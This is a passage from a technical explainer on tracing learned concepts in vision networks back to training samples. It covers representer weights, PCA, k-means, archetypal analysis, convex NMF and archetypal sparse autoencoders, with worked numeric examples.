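The negative weights helped explain a network's errors. One network, trained on animal photographs, misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. All four contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear next to something larger.

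Large weights can also help find wrong labels. In another test, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of cars and horses, then simulated an inspector checking the images in order of the size of their weights. Compared with influence functions, an older method that estimates how the loss would change if a training image counted for more or less, this found about as many errors and gave a more accurate classifier after retraining on the corrected labels. Weights that favour badly fitted samples are useful for this task, but that does not mean the samples they favour are typical of the concept.

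The main criticism is that the method covers only the output layer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) adds that it is unclear how to extend the method to lower layers, where reaching a point with zero derivative is harder. Yeh and colleagues say their theorem applies to any hidden layer with ReLU activations, which turn negative values into zero. But the theorem then explains only that layer's weights, given the activations that enter it.

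*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023), a later paper with two of the same authors, raises two problems with the expansion. First, the output layer of a trained network may not be a combination of the training activations, in which case the expansion describes only the imitation. Second, the weights are not unique, as is true of any unconstrained expansion. Tsai and colleagues use the weights from the loss derivative because they can be interpreted as sensitivities, but some other weights would give the same predictions.

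Tsai and colleagues also propose weights that add up each sample's loss derivatives over the course of training, instead of using only the derivative at the end. To compare the two, they removed up to 10% of the training images, starting with those estimated to lower a test image's score most, and measured how much the score rose. With the same measure of similarity between images, the average rise on CIFAR-10 was 3.26 for the accumulated weights and 2.27 for the weights from the end of training. On handwritten digits, it was 3.52 and 1.88. They suggest that the loss is so flat by the end of training that its derivative carries little information. If they are right, a sample that the network learned early and now fits perfectly can have a final weight near zero, even if it contributed a lot earlier in training.

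### Dictionaries found without labels

For methods that discover concepts, the sample weights follow from the codes. Suppose a method has settled on its codes $Z$. The dictionary that minimises $\|A - ZD\|_F^2$ must satisfy the least-squares condition

$$Z^\top (A - ZD) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad D = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top A,$$

as long as $Z^\top Z$ has an inverse. This has the form $D = WA$, with $W = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top$. So an ordinary SAE with the best dictionary for its codes also builds its atoms from activations, even though, as Fel and colleagues point out, its atoms are free to lie anywhere in the space.

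Take four patches. Two show a rabbit's ear covered in fur, and two show only fur. The SAE has an "ear" atom and a "fur" atom, and every code is 1 or 0:

| Patch | Code for ear | Code for fur | Weight in the ear atom | Weight in the fur atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| furry ear 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| furry ear 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fur 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| fur 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The ear atom is the average activation of furry-ear patches minus the average activation of fur patches. This is the difference of means from the start of this section, except that no analyst supplied the labels. The subtraction removes the fur component from the ear vector, but it also gives the trace negative entries for patches that contain no ear.

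In general, a patch has a positive weight in an atom if its code for that atom is higher than a linear regression over the whole dataset would predict from its codes for the other atoms, and a negative weight if it is lower. A patch whose code is zero therefore seldom has a weight of zero. For 32,000 atoms and 250 million activations, $W$ has 8 trillion entries, and most are probably non-zero even though $Z$ is sparse.

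A real SAE meets the least-squares condition only approximately, because training on small batches stops short of the exact minimum. If the decoder has an offset, one has to subtract it from $A$ first. Many SAEs also force every atom to have length one, which adds a diagonal matrix to $Z^\top Z$ but still leaves the atoms as combinations of activations. The exception is an atom that is never active. Its codes are all zero, so $Z^\top Z$ has no inverse and the data do not determine the atom.

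The same formula covers PCA. Write the centred activations as $A = U \Sigma V^\top$, the singular value decomposition, in which the columns of $V$ are the principal directions and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_j$. The weights for component $j$ are the entries of the $j$-th column of $U$, the left singular vector, divided by $\sigma_j$:

$$v_j = \sum_i \frac{u_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\, a_i, \qquad \frac{u_{ij}}{\sigma_j} = \frac{a_i \cdot v_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

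Since $a_i \cdot v_j$ is the code, each sample weight in PCA is the code divided by a constant, so ranking the images by code or by weight gives the same order. For the six striped and plain images, the first component again points along (1, 0), but each zebra now has a weight of 0.079 and the curtain only 0.026. PCA gives the most weight to the extreme samples, which the SVM leaves out. The walls have weights as large as the zebras' but negative. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, the trace doesn't show whether the component stands for stripes or for their absence.

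With k-means, $Z^\top Z$ is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes, so each member of a cluster has a weight of one divided by the cluster's size, and every other sample has a weight of zero. Of the methods in this section, only k-means always gives weights that are non-negative and add up to one. These weights are still not much use for tracing, because every member of a cluster has the same weight. Sorting 250 million activations into 32,000 clusters would put about 7,800 in each on average, and a person would have no reason to start with one patch rather than another.

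## How are concepts and their sample weights learned together?

PCA and sparse autoencoders choose codes and a dictionary, and the sample weights follow as a by-product, usually with negative entries. Another family of methods fits the sample weights directly. It minimises

$$\|A - ZWA\|_F^2$$

over both $Z$ and $W$, with constraints that keep the entries of $W$ readable. The atoms are the rows of $WA$, so each comes with a list of samples. Alcacer and colleagues compare the constraints that define the main members of this family:

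| Method | Codes of each activation | Sample weights of each atom |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal analysis | non-negative, add up to one | non-negative, add up to one |
| Convex NMF | non-negative | non-negative, add up to one |
| Archetypoid analysis | non-negative, add up to one | a single 1 |
| k-means | a single 1 | non-negative, add up to one |
| k-medoids | a single 1 | a single 1 |

For archetypal analysis and convex NMF, finding the best $Z$ with $W$ fixed is a convex problem, and so is finding the best $W$ with $Z$ fixed, but finding both at once is not. The usual algorithms therefore alternate between the two, and can end at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

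### Archetypal analysis

Cutler and Breiman's algorithm starts from initial archetypes. It holds these fixed and finds the mixture of archetypes closest to each activation, which gives the codes. This is a least-squares problem with only $k$ unknowns per activation.

It then fixes the codes and updates the archetypes one at a time. For archetype $j$, let $R$ be what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other archetypes, and let $z_j$ be the column of codes for archetype $j$. Then

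$$\|R - z_j d_j\|_F^2 = \text{constant} + \|z_j\|^2\,\|d_j - t_j\|^2, \quad \text{where} \quad t_j = \frac{z_j^\top R}{\|z_j\|^2}.$$

The point $t_j$ would be the best position for the archetype if it were unconstrained. Because the archetype must stay in the convex hull of the activations, its best position is the point of the hull closest to $t_j$, and the new sample weights are those of a mixture of activations that gives this point. Neither step can increase the error.

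Suppose two patches of rabbit ear have activations $e_1 = (5, 1)$ and $e_2 = (4, 2)$, and two patches of grass have $g_1 = (2, 4)$ and $g_2 = (1, 5)$. The two archetypes start at the averages of these pairs, (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5). The closest mixture to $e_1$ is the first archetype alone, since $e_1$ lies beyond it. The closest mixture to $e_2$ is five sixths of the first archetype and one sixth of the second, and for $g_1$ the proportions are reversed. The formula then gives $t_1 \approx (4.79, 1.21)$. This point is in the hull, so the first archetype moves there. One way to write it is 79% of $e_1$ and 21% of $e_2$, compared with 50% each before. Further rounds bring the archetypes closer to $e_1$ and $g_2$, where the error is zero.

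The archetype moves outwards because codes that add up to one cannot scale it up. An activation beyond all the archetypes therefore always leaves an error, and reducing that error moves the nearest archetypes towards the activation. Cutler and Breiman proved that, in general, when there is more than one archetype but fewer archetypes than data points on the boundary of the hull, some best solution has all the archetypes on that boundary. A single archetype is best placed at the average of the data.

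An archetype on the hull's boundary is also easier to trace. A hyperplane (a flat surface) passes through it with every activation either on the hyperplane or on one side of it. Giving positive weight to an activation off the hyperplane would pull the mixture off it too, so the archetype's trace can only include activations on the hyperplane. Unless more than $d$ activations lie there, the weights are unique and the trace has at most $d$ entries, which is 768 for DINOv2. Archetypal analysis thus removes most of the ambiguity that convex weights have for a concept inside the hull, though near-duplicates remain a problem.

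Archetypes may not be unique even if each has a unique trace. Alcacer and colleagues describe a theorem that a whole set of archetypes cannot be replaced by mixtures of one another if each archetype has a sample that contributes to no other archetype and an activation that contains no other archetype. Even then, a different starting point can lead to a different local optimum. A common way to choose a starting point is to pick one sample at random and then repeatedly add the sample with the largest total distance to those already chosen.

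They also show that moving the origin or rescaling the data leaves the best weights unchanged. The trace therefore does not depend on whether someone centred the activations first, although it can in methods whose codes need not add up to one.

One drawback of archetypal analysis for concept extraction is that a few outliers can pull archetypes toward them. A corrupted photograph with an extreme activation may determine an archetype almost by itself, and the archetype would then trace back almost entirely to that photograph. Versions of the method that give less weight to large errors reduce this problem.

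The other is the number of concepts. An activation in $d$ dimensions needs at most $d + 1$ archetypes, so if there are more, different mixtures can give the same activation, and the codes depend on the optimiser. Alcacer and colleagues consider this unusual in practice because most applications use few archetypes in many dimensions. But it is normal for neural network dictionaries, which often have thousands of atoms in 768 dimensions.

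### Convex non-negative matrix factorisation

Convex NMF drops the requirement that the codes add up to one. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced it as a version of NMF whose atoms a person can interpret as weighted averages of data points. If a faint rabbit ear's activation is half as long as a clear one's, it gets half the code. Archetypal analysis would have to represent the faint ear as a mixture of the clear ear and some archetype near the origin.

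The algorithm needs only the dot products between activations, which form the matrix $K = AA^\top$. It separates this into two matrices without negative entries, $K = K^+ - K^-$, where $K^+$ keeps the positive entries and $K^-$ holds the sizes of the negative ones. In the notation used here, the two updates are

$$Z \leftarrow Z \odot \sqrt{\frac{K^+W^\top + ZWK^-W^\top}{K^-W^\top + ZWK^+W^\top}}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \sqrt{\frac{Z^\top K^+ + Z^\top Z W K^-}{Z^\top K^- + Z^\top Z W K^+}},$$

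where $\odot$, the division and the square root all work entry by entry.

Each entry of $Z$ and $W$ is multiplied by a non-negative number, so both stay non-negative. This is also why the activations can have any sign. Unlike ordinary NMF, convex NMF doesn't restrict the signs of the atoms, so an atom can have a negative coordinate if its samples do. Ding and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the data to remove negative values. On a dataset of waveforms, this lowered the share of samples that convex NMF assigned to the correct class from 57% to 53%.

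If an entry stays positive, its updates stop only when the numerator equals the denominator, which means the derivative of the error with respect to that entry is zero. An entry that starts at zero can never become positive, so Ding and colleagues start from a k-means solution or an earlier factorisation and add a constant to make all entries positive. They report that the method typically takes about 100 iterations.

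### One update in numbers

Take one atom and three patches with the activations $a_1 = (2, 1)$, $a_2 = (2, -1)$ and $a_3 = (-1, 2)$. The current codes are 1, 1 and 0, so the atom should represent the first two patches and ignore the third. Each patch starts with a sample weight of 1/3, which puts the atom at (1, 0.67). The dot products are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 5 & -4 \\ 0 & -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

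and $Z^\top Z = 2$. The only negative entry is the one between the second and third patches, so $K^-$ contains a 4 in those two positions and zeros elsewhere. The update for $W$ gives:

| Patch | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio | Factor (square root) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 8 + 0 | 0 + 5.33 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0.408 |
| $a_2$ | 8 + 2.67 | 0 + 5.33 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.471 |
| $a_3$ | 0 + 2.67 | 4 + 3.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.201 |

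The atom moves to (1.56, 0.34), and the squared error on the first two patches falls from 4.89 to 2.62. With these codes, the lowest possible error is 2, when the atom is at (2, 0), the average of the two patches.

The new weights add up to 1.08 because the update keeps them non-negative but doesn't constrain their sum. Dividing the weights by 1.08 and multiplying the codes by 1.08 leaves $ZW$ unchanged, so one can restore the sum to 1 at any time. The rescaled weights are 38%, 44% and 19%.

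If we keep the codes fixed and repeat the update, the atom converges to (2, 0) and the weights settle at about 0.42, 0.64 and 0.11. The third patch keeps about a tenth of the total weight even though its code is zero. It isn't needed, because half of $a_1$ plus half of $a_2$ gives the same atom. It stays in the trace because it started with some weight, and once the atom is in the right place, nothing in the objective favours removing it. Its presence in the trace therefore reflects the algorithm's starting point rather than the concept.

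### Extreme samples and typical samples

Archetypes lie at the edge of the data, so their traces lead to extreme examples. Ding and colleagues expect the atoms of convex NMF to be more like cluster centres, and their experiments support this. In an example with seven data points in five dimensions, they scaled all the atoms to length one and compared them with the k-means averages. The distance was 0.08 for convex NMF and 0.53 for semi-NMF, a variant that lets the atoms lie anywhere. On four random datasets with three clusters each, the atoms of convex NMF were almost always inside the clusters, while those of semi-NMF tended to be far from the centres.

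The objective does not guarantee this. The table below uses the two ears and two patches of grass from before, and adds a faint ear with activation (2.5, 0.5), half of $e_1$. The atoms are fixed at the positions in the second column, and each method uses the best codes it allows.

| Codes allowed by | Position of the atoms | Error on the four clear patches | Error on the faint ear |
|---|---|---|---|
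| k-means | averages of the pairs | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Archetypal analysis | $e_1$ and $g_2$ | 0 | 4.5 |
| Convex NMF | averages of the pairs | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Convex NMF | $e_1$ and $g_2$ | 0 | 0 |

Here convex NMF also does best with atoms at the extremes. A code can scale an atom by any amount but cannot change its direction, so the atoms have to cover the outermost *directions* in the data, whereas in archetypal analysis they have to cover the outermost *points*. Ding and colleagues describe two starting points, and one is a k-means solution that already puts the atoms at cluster averages, which may partly explain their result. Noise may also contribute, because averaging over many patches cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, and this can matter more than covering the last few degrees of the cone.

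In a high-dimensional space, an "extreme" activation is also not necessarily unusual. If 250 million activations were random noise in 768 dimensions, almost every one would be a corner of the hull. Real activations have more structure than noise, but a patch at the edge may still look ordinary to a person.

Ding and colleagues argue that convex NMF tends to give sparse codes and sparse sample weights. They prove that in the limiting case where the data vary equally in all directions, the best solution builds each atom from a single sample. They also note that when there are more samples than dimensions, convex NMF has more parameters than semi-NMF ($2kn$ versus $kd + kn$) even though it is more restricted, and conclude that some of its parameters must be zero. But the extra parameters could just as well be redundant, as in the example above, where many sets of weights gave the same atom.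 Their measurements on seven real datasets don't cover how many samples each atom needed, only the codes, of which 49% to 64% were non-zero for convex NMF and 82% to nearly 100% for semi-NMF.

They also propose a variant, Cluster-NMF, in which each atom's sample weights are proportional to its codes. The patches that contain the most of a concept therefore also contribute the most to its vector, so a gallery of the patches with the largest codes is a correct trace. PCA also has this property, but unlike Cluster-NMF, it allows negative weights.

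### Atoms outside the data

Ordinary NMF has no sample weights in its objective. CRAFT, a concept-extraction method from 2023, uses it on the activations of image crops, from a layer whose outputs are never negative. For the five patches above, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) give zero error, just like $e_1$ and $g_2$, and so do many pairs in between. The first of these atoms is

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{5}{24}\,e_1 - \tfrac{1}{24}\,g_2,$$

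which is some ear minus a little grass. No non-negative combination of the five patches gives this vector, because all of them have a positive second coordinate. Alcacer and colleagues describe the same tendency. The atoms of NMF open a cone around the data, and a wider cone fits equally well, so the atoms can drift away from anything the data contain. Some versions of NMF therefore penalise the size of the cone.

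An atom outside the convex hull of the data is sometimes useful, for example to represent an ear when every ear in the data appears with fur. One relaxation of archetypal analysis lets each atom's weights sum to any value between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$ for some small $\delta$. The atoms can then lie slightly outside the hull, and each can still be traced to samples through non-negative weights.

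### One sample per concept

In archetypoid analysis, every atom is the activation of an actual sample, so its trace has a single entry, the minimum possible. The usual algorithm first builds a set of $k$ samples, then tries swapping one of them for a sample outside the set. It computes new codes for each candidate swap and keeps the swap that lowers the error most. With $n$ samples, each round has $k(n - k)$ candidates, or about 8 trillion for 32,000 atoms and 250 million activations.

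*Separable NMF* avoids the search by assuming that, for each concept, at least one activation contains only that concept. All the other activations are then non-negative combinations of these pure ones. Finding the best factorisation is intractable for NMF in general, but under this assumption fast algorithms can find the pure activations one by one. One such algorithm selects the longest activation, removes its direction from all the activations, and repeats this on what remains. Among the ear and grass patches, it would select $e_1$, which ties with $g_2$ for longest, and then $g_2$, after which nothing remains. The algorithm works if the codes of each activation add up to at most one, as they do here. Assuming pure activations is demanding for a neural network, since a patch of rabbit ear usually also contains fur, a colour and some background.

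Prototype networks build individual training samples into the classifier. ProtoPNet (2019) learns several vectors, called prototypes, for each class and classifies an image by how similar its patches are to them. At intervals during training, it replaces each prototype with the closest patch activation from that class's training images, so each prototype then corresponds to one patch of one image.

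A row of $W$ with a single 1 takes almost no storage and its weight is unambiguous, but it remains unclear what the concept is. If the prototype for a bird species is a patch with a red beak against the sky, the trace doesn't show whether the beak, the colour or the sky matters. With twenty patches, a person could look for what they have in common. ProtoPNet's projection also happens after the vector has been learned, so the patch is only the learned vector's nearest neighbour and may have had little influence on it.

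### Rebuilding samples from other samples

One can also leave out the atoms at first and rebuild each activation from a few of the others. *Sparse subspace clustering* looks for weights $c_i$ that minimise

$$\|a_i - c_i A\|^2 + \lambda \|c_i\|_1, \quad \text{with } c_{ii} = 0,$$

where the last condition prevents an activation from explaining itself. The weights can be negative. If the activations lie close to several low-dimensional subspaces, a sparse solution tends to use samples from the same subspace, since few of those are enough. The method then treats the sizes of the weights as links in a network of samples and divides this network into groups. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery, a method for image classifiers, uses these groups to define its concepts.

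Each concept is then a subspace spanned by several directions. *FeatInv* (2025) describes the method as splitting every activation into one part for each concept and one part perpendicular to all the concepts. These parts add up exactly to the activation. The length of a concept's part shows how strongly that concept is present at the activation's location in the image. *FeatInv* adds that the resulting maps of concept strength are often rather diffuse.

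A subspace has no single list of sample weights. PCA on a group's members gives a set of directions, each of which can be written as a combination of activations, but any rotation of these directions within the subspace describes it equally well and has different weights. The group of patches that can be reconstructed from one another is a more stable thing to show a person.

Alcacer and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds archetypes by first writing each activation as a convex combination of the others, $A \approx BA$, and then factorising the weights, $B \approx ZW$. The second step does not use the activations. As in sparse subspace clustering, the matrix $B$ has one row and one column for every sample.

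### Uses on neural networks

Kowal and colleagues used convex NMF in 2024 to find concepts in video transformers, whose activations can be positive or negative. They grouped the activations of each video into regions that continue over several frames, then factorised the averages of these regions. Each sample weight therefore belongs to a region of a particular clip, with a position in both time and the picture. Averaging also leaves far fewer rows than there are activations, which makes the method practical to compute.

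Archetypal analysis has been less common, though Alcacer and colleagues mention a study that ran it on the hidden layer of an image classifier to define artistic styles. Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) applied it layer by layer to trained convolutional networks and vision transformers in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*. They selected the samples by fitting the model, whereas Crabbé and colleagues needed the user to supply a set of examples. They report that the archetypes were robust and did not depend on the dataset.

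Fitting archetypes to a finished network leaves an error, and the network may use information that the archetypes miss. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) address this by replacing the activation after each chosen layer with the nearest mixture of $K$ archetypes. The next layer receives only this mixture. They train the archetypes and the network together on the network's normal task.

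Using archetypes lowered accuracy moderately. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs, reached 78.6% accuracy on the 1,000 classes with archetypes at its last layer and 81.2% without them. On a subset with 100 classes, the figures were 91.7% and 94.6%. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer was almost as accurate with only ten archetypes (94.46%) as without them (94.47%), though there the archetypes applied to one summary vector per image.

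In the ImageNet models, each position in the picture has its own mixture, and a linear classifier takes the average over all positions as input, so each archetype's contribution to a class score at each position can be computed exactly. In a picture of a hognose snake, most positions were near an archetype for small snakes in a scene, while the positions on the head were near one for the scale pattern of hognose snakes. Wedenborg and colleagues acknowledge that when more layers follow, the codes describe only their own layer, and one has to test their effect on the output. In a convolutional network, removing the archetype with the largest code changed more predictions than removing a random one.

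Tracing these archetypes to photographs is less direct. To save memory, the method first learns a small set of reference points, each a convex combination of training inputs, and then builds the archetypes from the activations of these points. If the inputs are photographs, each reference point is a blend of several photographs. The network's activation for this blend generally differs from a weighted average of the activations for the separate photographs, so the archetype is not a convex combination of activations from real photographs. The ImageNet models avoid this problem because their reference points come from the activations at single positions. To show what an archetype represents, Wedenborg and colleagues use the training images nearest to it or those with the largest codes, rather than those with the largest sample weights.

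The softmax function that produces the weights also never outputs exactly zero, so every reference point contributes at least slightly to every archetype, and a person still has to choose where to cut off the list. The result explains the network with archetypes, and that network may have learned different concepts from the original.

### The size of the weight matrix

A dictionary for a single class is easy to store. About 1,300 ImageNet photographs of one class, with 196 patches each, produce roughly 255,000 activations. With 25 concepts, $W$ has 6.4 million entries and needs about 25 megabytes at four bytes per number.

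Convex NMF already needs a lot of memory at this size, because its updates use the positive and negative parts of $K$, which has a row and a column for every activation. For one class, $K$ would occupy 260 gigabytes. Archetypal analysis can avoid forming $K$, because its gradient contains only the product $AA^\top W^\top$, and one can compute $A^\top W^\top$ first. The separate parts $K^+$ and $K^-$ do not factorise like this. If no activation has a negative entry, $K^-$ is zero and convex NMF can use the same shortcut.

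For all of ImageNet, with 250 million activations and 32,000 concepts, $W$ has 8 trillion entries and takes up 32 terabytes. The dictionary takes up less than 100 megabytes. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, keeps two running averages for each number it adjusts, which brings the total for $W$ to 96 terabytes.

Nearly all of this is for weights that could be zero. By Carathéodory's theorem, 769 samples per concept are enough, so the whole dictionary can be represented exactly with at most 25 million non-zero weights. Stored as a list of sample numbers and weights, these would take up about 200 megabytes. But nobody knows beforehand which samples to use.

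Some algorithms store only the nonzero weights. One is the Frank-Wolfe method, which Alcacer and colleagues list among the options for archetypal analysis. At each step, it moves each atom towards the one sample with the largest estimated reduction in error, so an atom that starts at a single sample combines at most 101 samples after 100 steps. But to find the next sample, the method has to compare each atom's gradient with all 250 million activations. This requires reading 768 gigabytes of data and performing about 6 quadrillion multiplications per step, whereas an ordinary SAE needs only a small batch per step.

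## How does the archetypal sparse autoencoder handle hundreds of millions of activations?

The archetypal SAE trains on small batches, like an ordinary SAE, but still builds each atom as a convex combination of activations. To make this possible, Fel and colleagues limit the points that an atom can draw on. Before training, they sort all the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means and keep only the average of each cluster, its *centroid*. The centroids are the rows of a fixed matrix $C$, and the dictionary is

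$$D = WC,$$

where each row of $W$ is non-negative and adds up to one. Training changes $W$ but not $C$.

Each centroid is an average of activations, so a convex combination of centroids is also a convex combination of activations. Every atom can therefore still be traced to patches, though each centroid represents about 7,800 patches on average.

With 32,000 atoms, $W$ now has about 1 billion entries instead of 8 trillion. It takes up 4 gigabytes, or 12 gigabytes during training with Adam, when the full matrix would take up 96 terabytes. Computing $WC$ takes about 800 billion multiplications per step. K-means takes about 6 quadrillion to compare every activation with every centroid, as many as one step of the Frank-Wolfe method. But k-means makes these comparisons only before training, whereas Frank-Wolfe repeats them at every step.

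The smaller matrix doesn't make the weights unique. With 32,000 centroids in 768 dimensions, there are at least 31,231 independent ways to change an atom's weights without changing the atom or the sum of the weights. The only limit is that no weight may become negative. Two runs could therefore produce the same dictionary with different traces.

### One training step

Fel and colleagues mostly use the encoder of a TopK SAE, the kind that keeps only the largest few codes. Only the dictionary is new. Each step works as follows:

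1. Set all negative entries of $W$ to zero (the ReLU function) and divide each row by its sum.
2. Compute the dictionary $D = WC$.
3. Compute the codes for a batch of activations, reconstruct the batch as $ZD$ and measure the error.
4. Adjust the encoder and $W$ by gradient descent.

Suppose the error would fall fastest if an atom moved in the direction $g$. Plain gradient descent then changes the weight of each centroid $c_i$ in proportion to $g \cdot c_i$. Take three invented centroids and an atom that starts at the first of them. If $g = (1, -1)$ and the step size is 0.1, the weights change like this:

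| Centroid | Weight before | Change | After the ReLU | After division by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floppy ear (3, 1) | 1 | +0.2 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| upright ear (4, 0) | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| grass (1, 5) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The atom moves from (3, 1) to (3.25, 0.75), which is in the direction of $g$.

The grass centroid's weight can become positive again if a later batch pulls the atom towards grass. The code applies the ReLU to the stored weights outside the gradient calculation, so a centroid with a weight of zero still has a gradient. In convex NMF, by contrast, a weight that reaches zero stays at zero.

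The first step does not find the closest valid weights, although Fel and colleagues describe it as a projection onto the set of valid weights. Finding the closest ones would require subtracting the same amount from each weight and then setting negative values to zero, which here gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Because the first step divides instead of subtracting, it does not remove small positive weights. The training objective also has no term that encourages few nonzero weights, so an atom may end up with many small ones.

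$W$ starts as the identity matrix, with a single 1 in each row, so each atom starts as the centroid with the same index. If there are fewer atoms than centroids, the remaining centroids start with no weight in any atom. Two runs with the same centroids therefore start from identical dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung argue that this undermines the usual test of stability.

Harvard's Kempner Institute publishes the code in a software library. According to *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, a page of the library's documentation, the software merges $W$ and $C$ into a single dictionary after training. The finished SAE is then as fast as an ordinary one. But tracing requires keeping $W$, because the merged dictionary does not determine the weights.

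The library also trains a positive number that multiplies the atoms, unless the user turns this off. The atoms then lie in the cone of the centroids but may be outside their hull. This scaling does not change an atom's direction or the proportions of its sample weights, so the trace stays the same. Another page of the documentation, the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, describes a version that uses a different encoder, JumpReLU, which sets a code to zero if it falls below a threshold.

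### Which points to keep

In principle, the best points to keep are the corners (extreme points) of the convex hull. Every other point in the hull is a mixture of corners, so a matrix $C$ containing all the corners would allow the same atoms as the full data. But finding the corners is infeasible with hundreds of millions of points in 768 dimensions, and there may be far more than 32,000 of them.

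Fel and colleagues compared five ways of choosing $C$:

- K-means keeps the average of each cluster.
- The local outlier factor compares each activation with its neighbours to detect unusual ones.
- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly to find points that are easy to separate from the rest.
- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the regions where activations are dense.
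- The reduced convex hull keeps the corners that remain after PCA has compressed the activations to ten dimensions.

Of these methods, k-means worked best in tests on DINOv2 without the relaxation described below, even though it preserves corners poorly. An average of different activations is never a corner of their hull, so k-means keeps a corner only if that activation has a cluster to itself. K-means probably did well because the training error is summed over all patches, so common patterns affect it much more than rare extremes. The hull in ten dimensions also misses any activation that is extreme only in the other 758.

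In *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the method, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that reducing the data to centroids loses some coverage.

### The relaxed version

To compensate for the missing corners, the relaxed version (RA-SAE) adds a small learned shift to each atom:

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ has one row per atom and starts at zero. The setting $\delta$ limits its size, and with $\delta = 0$, the atoms stay inside the hull of the centroids.

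K-means with two clusters gives a centroid at (4.5, 1.5) for the two rabbit ears at (5, 1) and (4, 2), and one at (1.5, 4.5) for the two patches of grass at (2, 4) and (1, 5). Non-negative codes cannot rebuild the ear at (5, 1) from these centroids, because it lies outside their cone. The closest they can get is (4.8, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.4. If $\Lambda$ shifts the ear atom by (0.12, −0.58), the atom points in the direction of (5, 1) and the error disappears.

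This shift has a length of 0.59. Fel and colleagues' paper limits the squared norm of $\Lambda$ to $\delta$, but their code limits the length of each row to $\delta$. For a single atom, this shift therefore requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.35 under the paper's rule and 0.59 under the code's. At $\delta = 0.01$, one of the values they tested, the paper's rule allows a shift of length 0.1 and the code's allows only 0.01.

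The shorter an atom is, the more a given $\delta$ can change its direction. The paper describes standardising every coordinate of the activations, which would give them a typical length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. A shift of length 1 can turn an atom of that length by only about 2 degrees. But an atom that mixes very different centroids can be much shorter, because they partly cancel out, and the same shift can turn an atom of length 2 by up to 30 degrees. The sample weights account only for $WC$, so they could then be a poor guide to the atom's direction.

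Standardisation also raises doubts about the reason for the relaxation. It centres the data, which moves the centroids in the example to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). All four patches are then positive multiples of one or the other, so non-negative codes rebuild them exactly without any shift.

This also holds in 768 dimensions if the centroids span the whole space, because their convex combinations can then point in any direction, as those of centred activations can. Any unconstrained dictionary will fit inside the hull if all its atoms are shrunk by the same large enough factor. Enlarging the codes to match keeps the reconstructions and the order of the codes the same, so a TopK encoder selects the same atoms.

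In principle, then, the constraint should not worsen reconstruction on centred data, even if $C$ contains no corners. Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations and still found worse reconstruction with the constraint, which suggests that the difficulty lies in training. For example, the atoms might have to be so short that the codes would be extremely large. When activations are not centred, missing corners can limit reconstruction. Both cases are relevant because the public code omits the standardisation that the paper describes.

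### The experimental setup

Fel and colleagues applied the method to the vision models DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50. They trained most of the dictionaries on activations from ImageNet, but used synthetic collages for one benchmark. One pass through the ImageNet photographs (an *epoch*) gave more than 250 million activations for DINOv2 and more than 60 million for ConvNeXt, which has only 7 × 7 positions per photograph. Training on ImageNet lasted 50 epochs, so the SAE for DINOv2 processed about 12.5 billion activations, counting repeats.

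By default, the dictionaries have five times as many atoms as the activations have dimensions, or 3,840 for DINOv2 and 10,240 for ConvNeXt. One benchmark varied the dictionary size from 512 to about 32,000 atoms and $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Even with 3,840 atoms, $W$ has 123 million entries, about 42 times as many as the dictionary it produces.

The comparison methods were three ordinary SAEs, semi-NMF and convex NMF. To make the two NMF methods work at this scale, Fel and colleagues replaced the classical algorithms with gradient descent and used an L1 penalty to control sparsity. Poor results for convex NMF in these experiments could therefore be due partly to this training procedure rather than to the method's constraints.

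### Why an ordinary SAE's atoms leave the data

Fel and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for the constraint. They start with how ordinary training moves a dictionary. For fixed codes, each gradient step changes $D$ in proportion to

$$Z^\top A - Z^\top Z D.$$

The first term moves each atom towards a non-negative combination of activations. Fel and colleagues call the second an "out-of-data term" because it depends on the current dictionary and therefore on the random starting point. They suggest that it may dominate in high dimensions, which could explain why ordinary SAEs differ between runs.

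The second term pushes atoms out of the data's cone because it subtracts from each atom what the other atoms already explain. For example, an "ear" atom loses its fur component and acquires negative sample weights. But if the codes stay fixed and $Z^\top Z$ has an inverse, small enough steps lead to the same least-squares dictionary from any starting point. Any lasting effect of the random start must therefore come from the codes, which change along with the dictionary during training.

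### What holds by construction

Two of the paper's four propositions follow directly from the form of the dictionary. By Proposition E.1, the atoms lie in the convex hull of the activations, and the reconstructions lie in the cone generated by the activations. The first part restates the constraint on $W$, and the second holds because $ZD = (ZW)A$ and $ZW$ has no negative entries.

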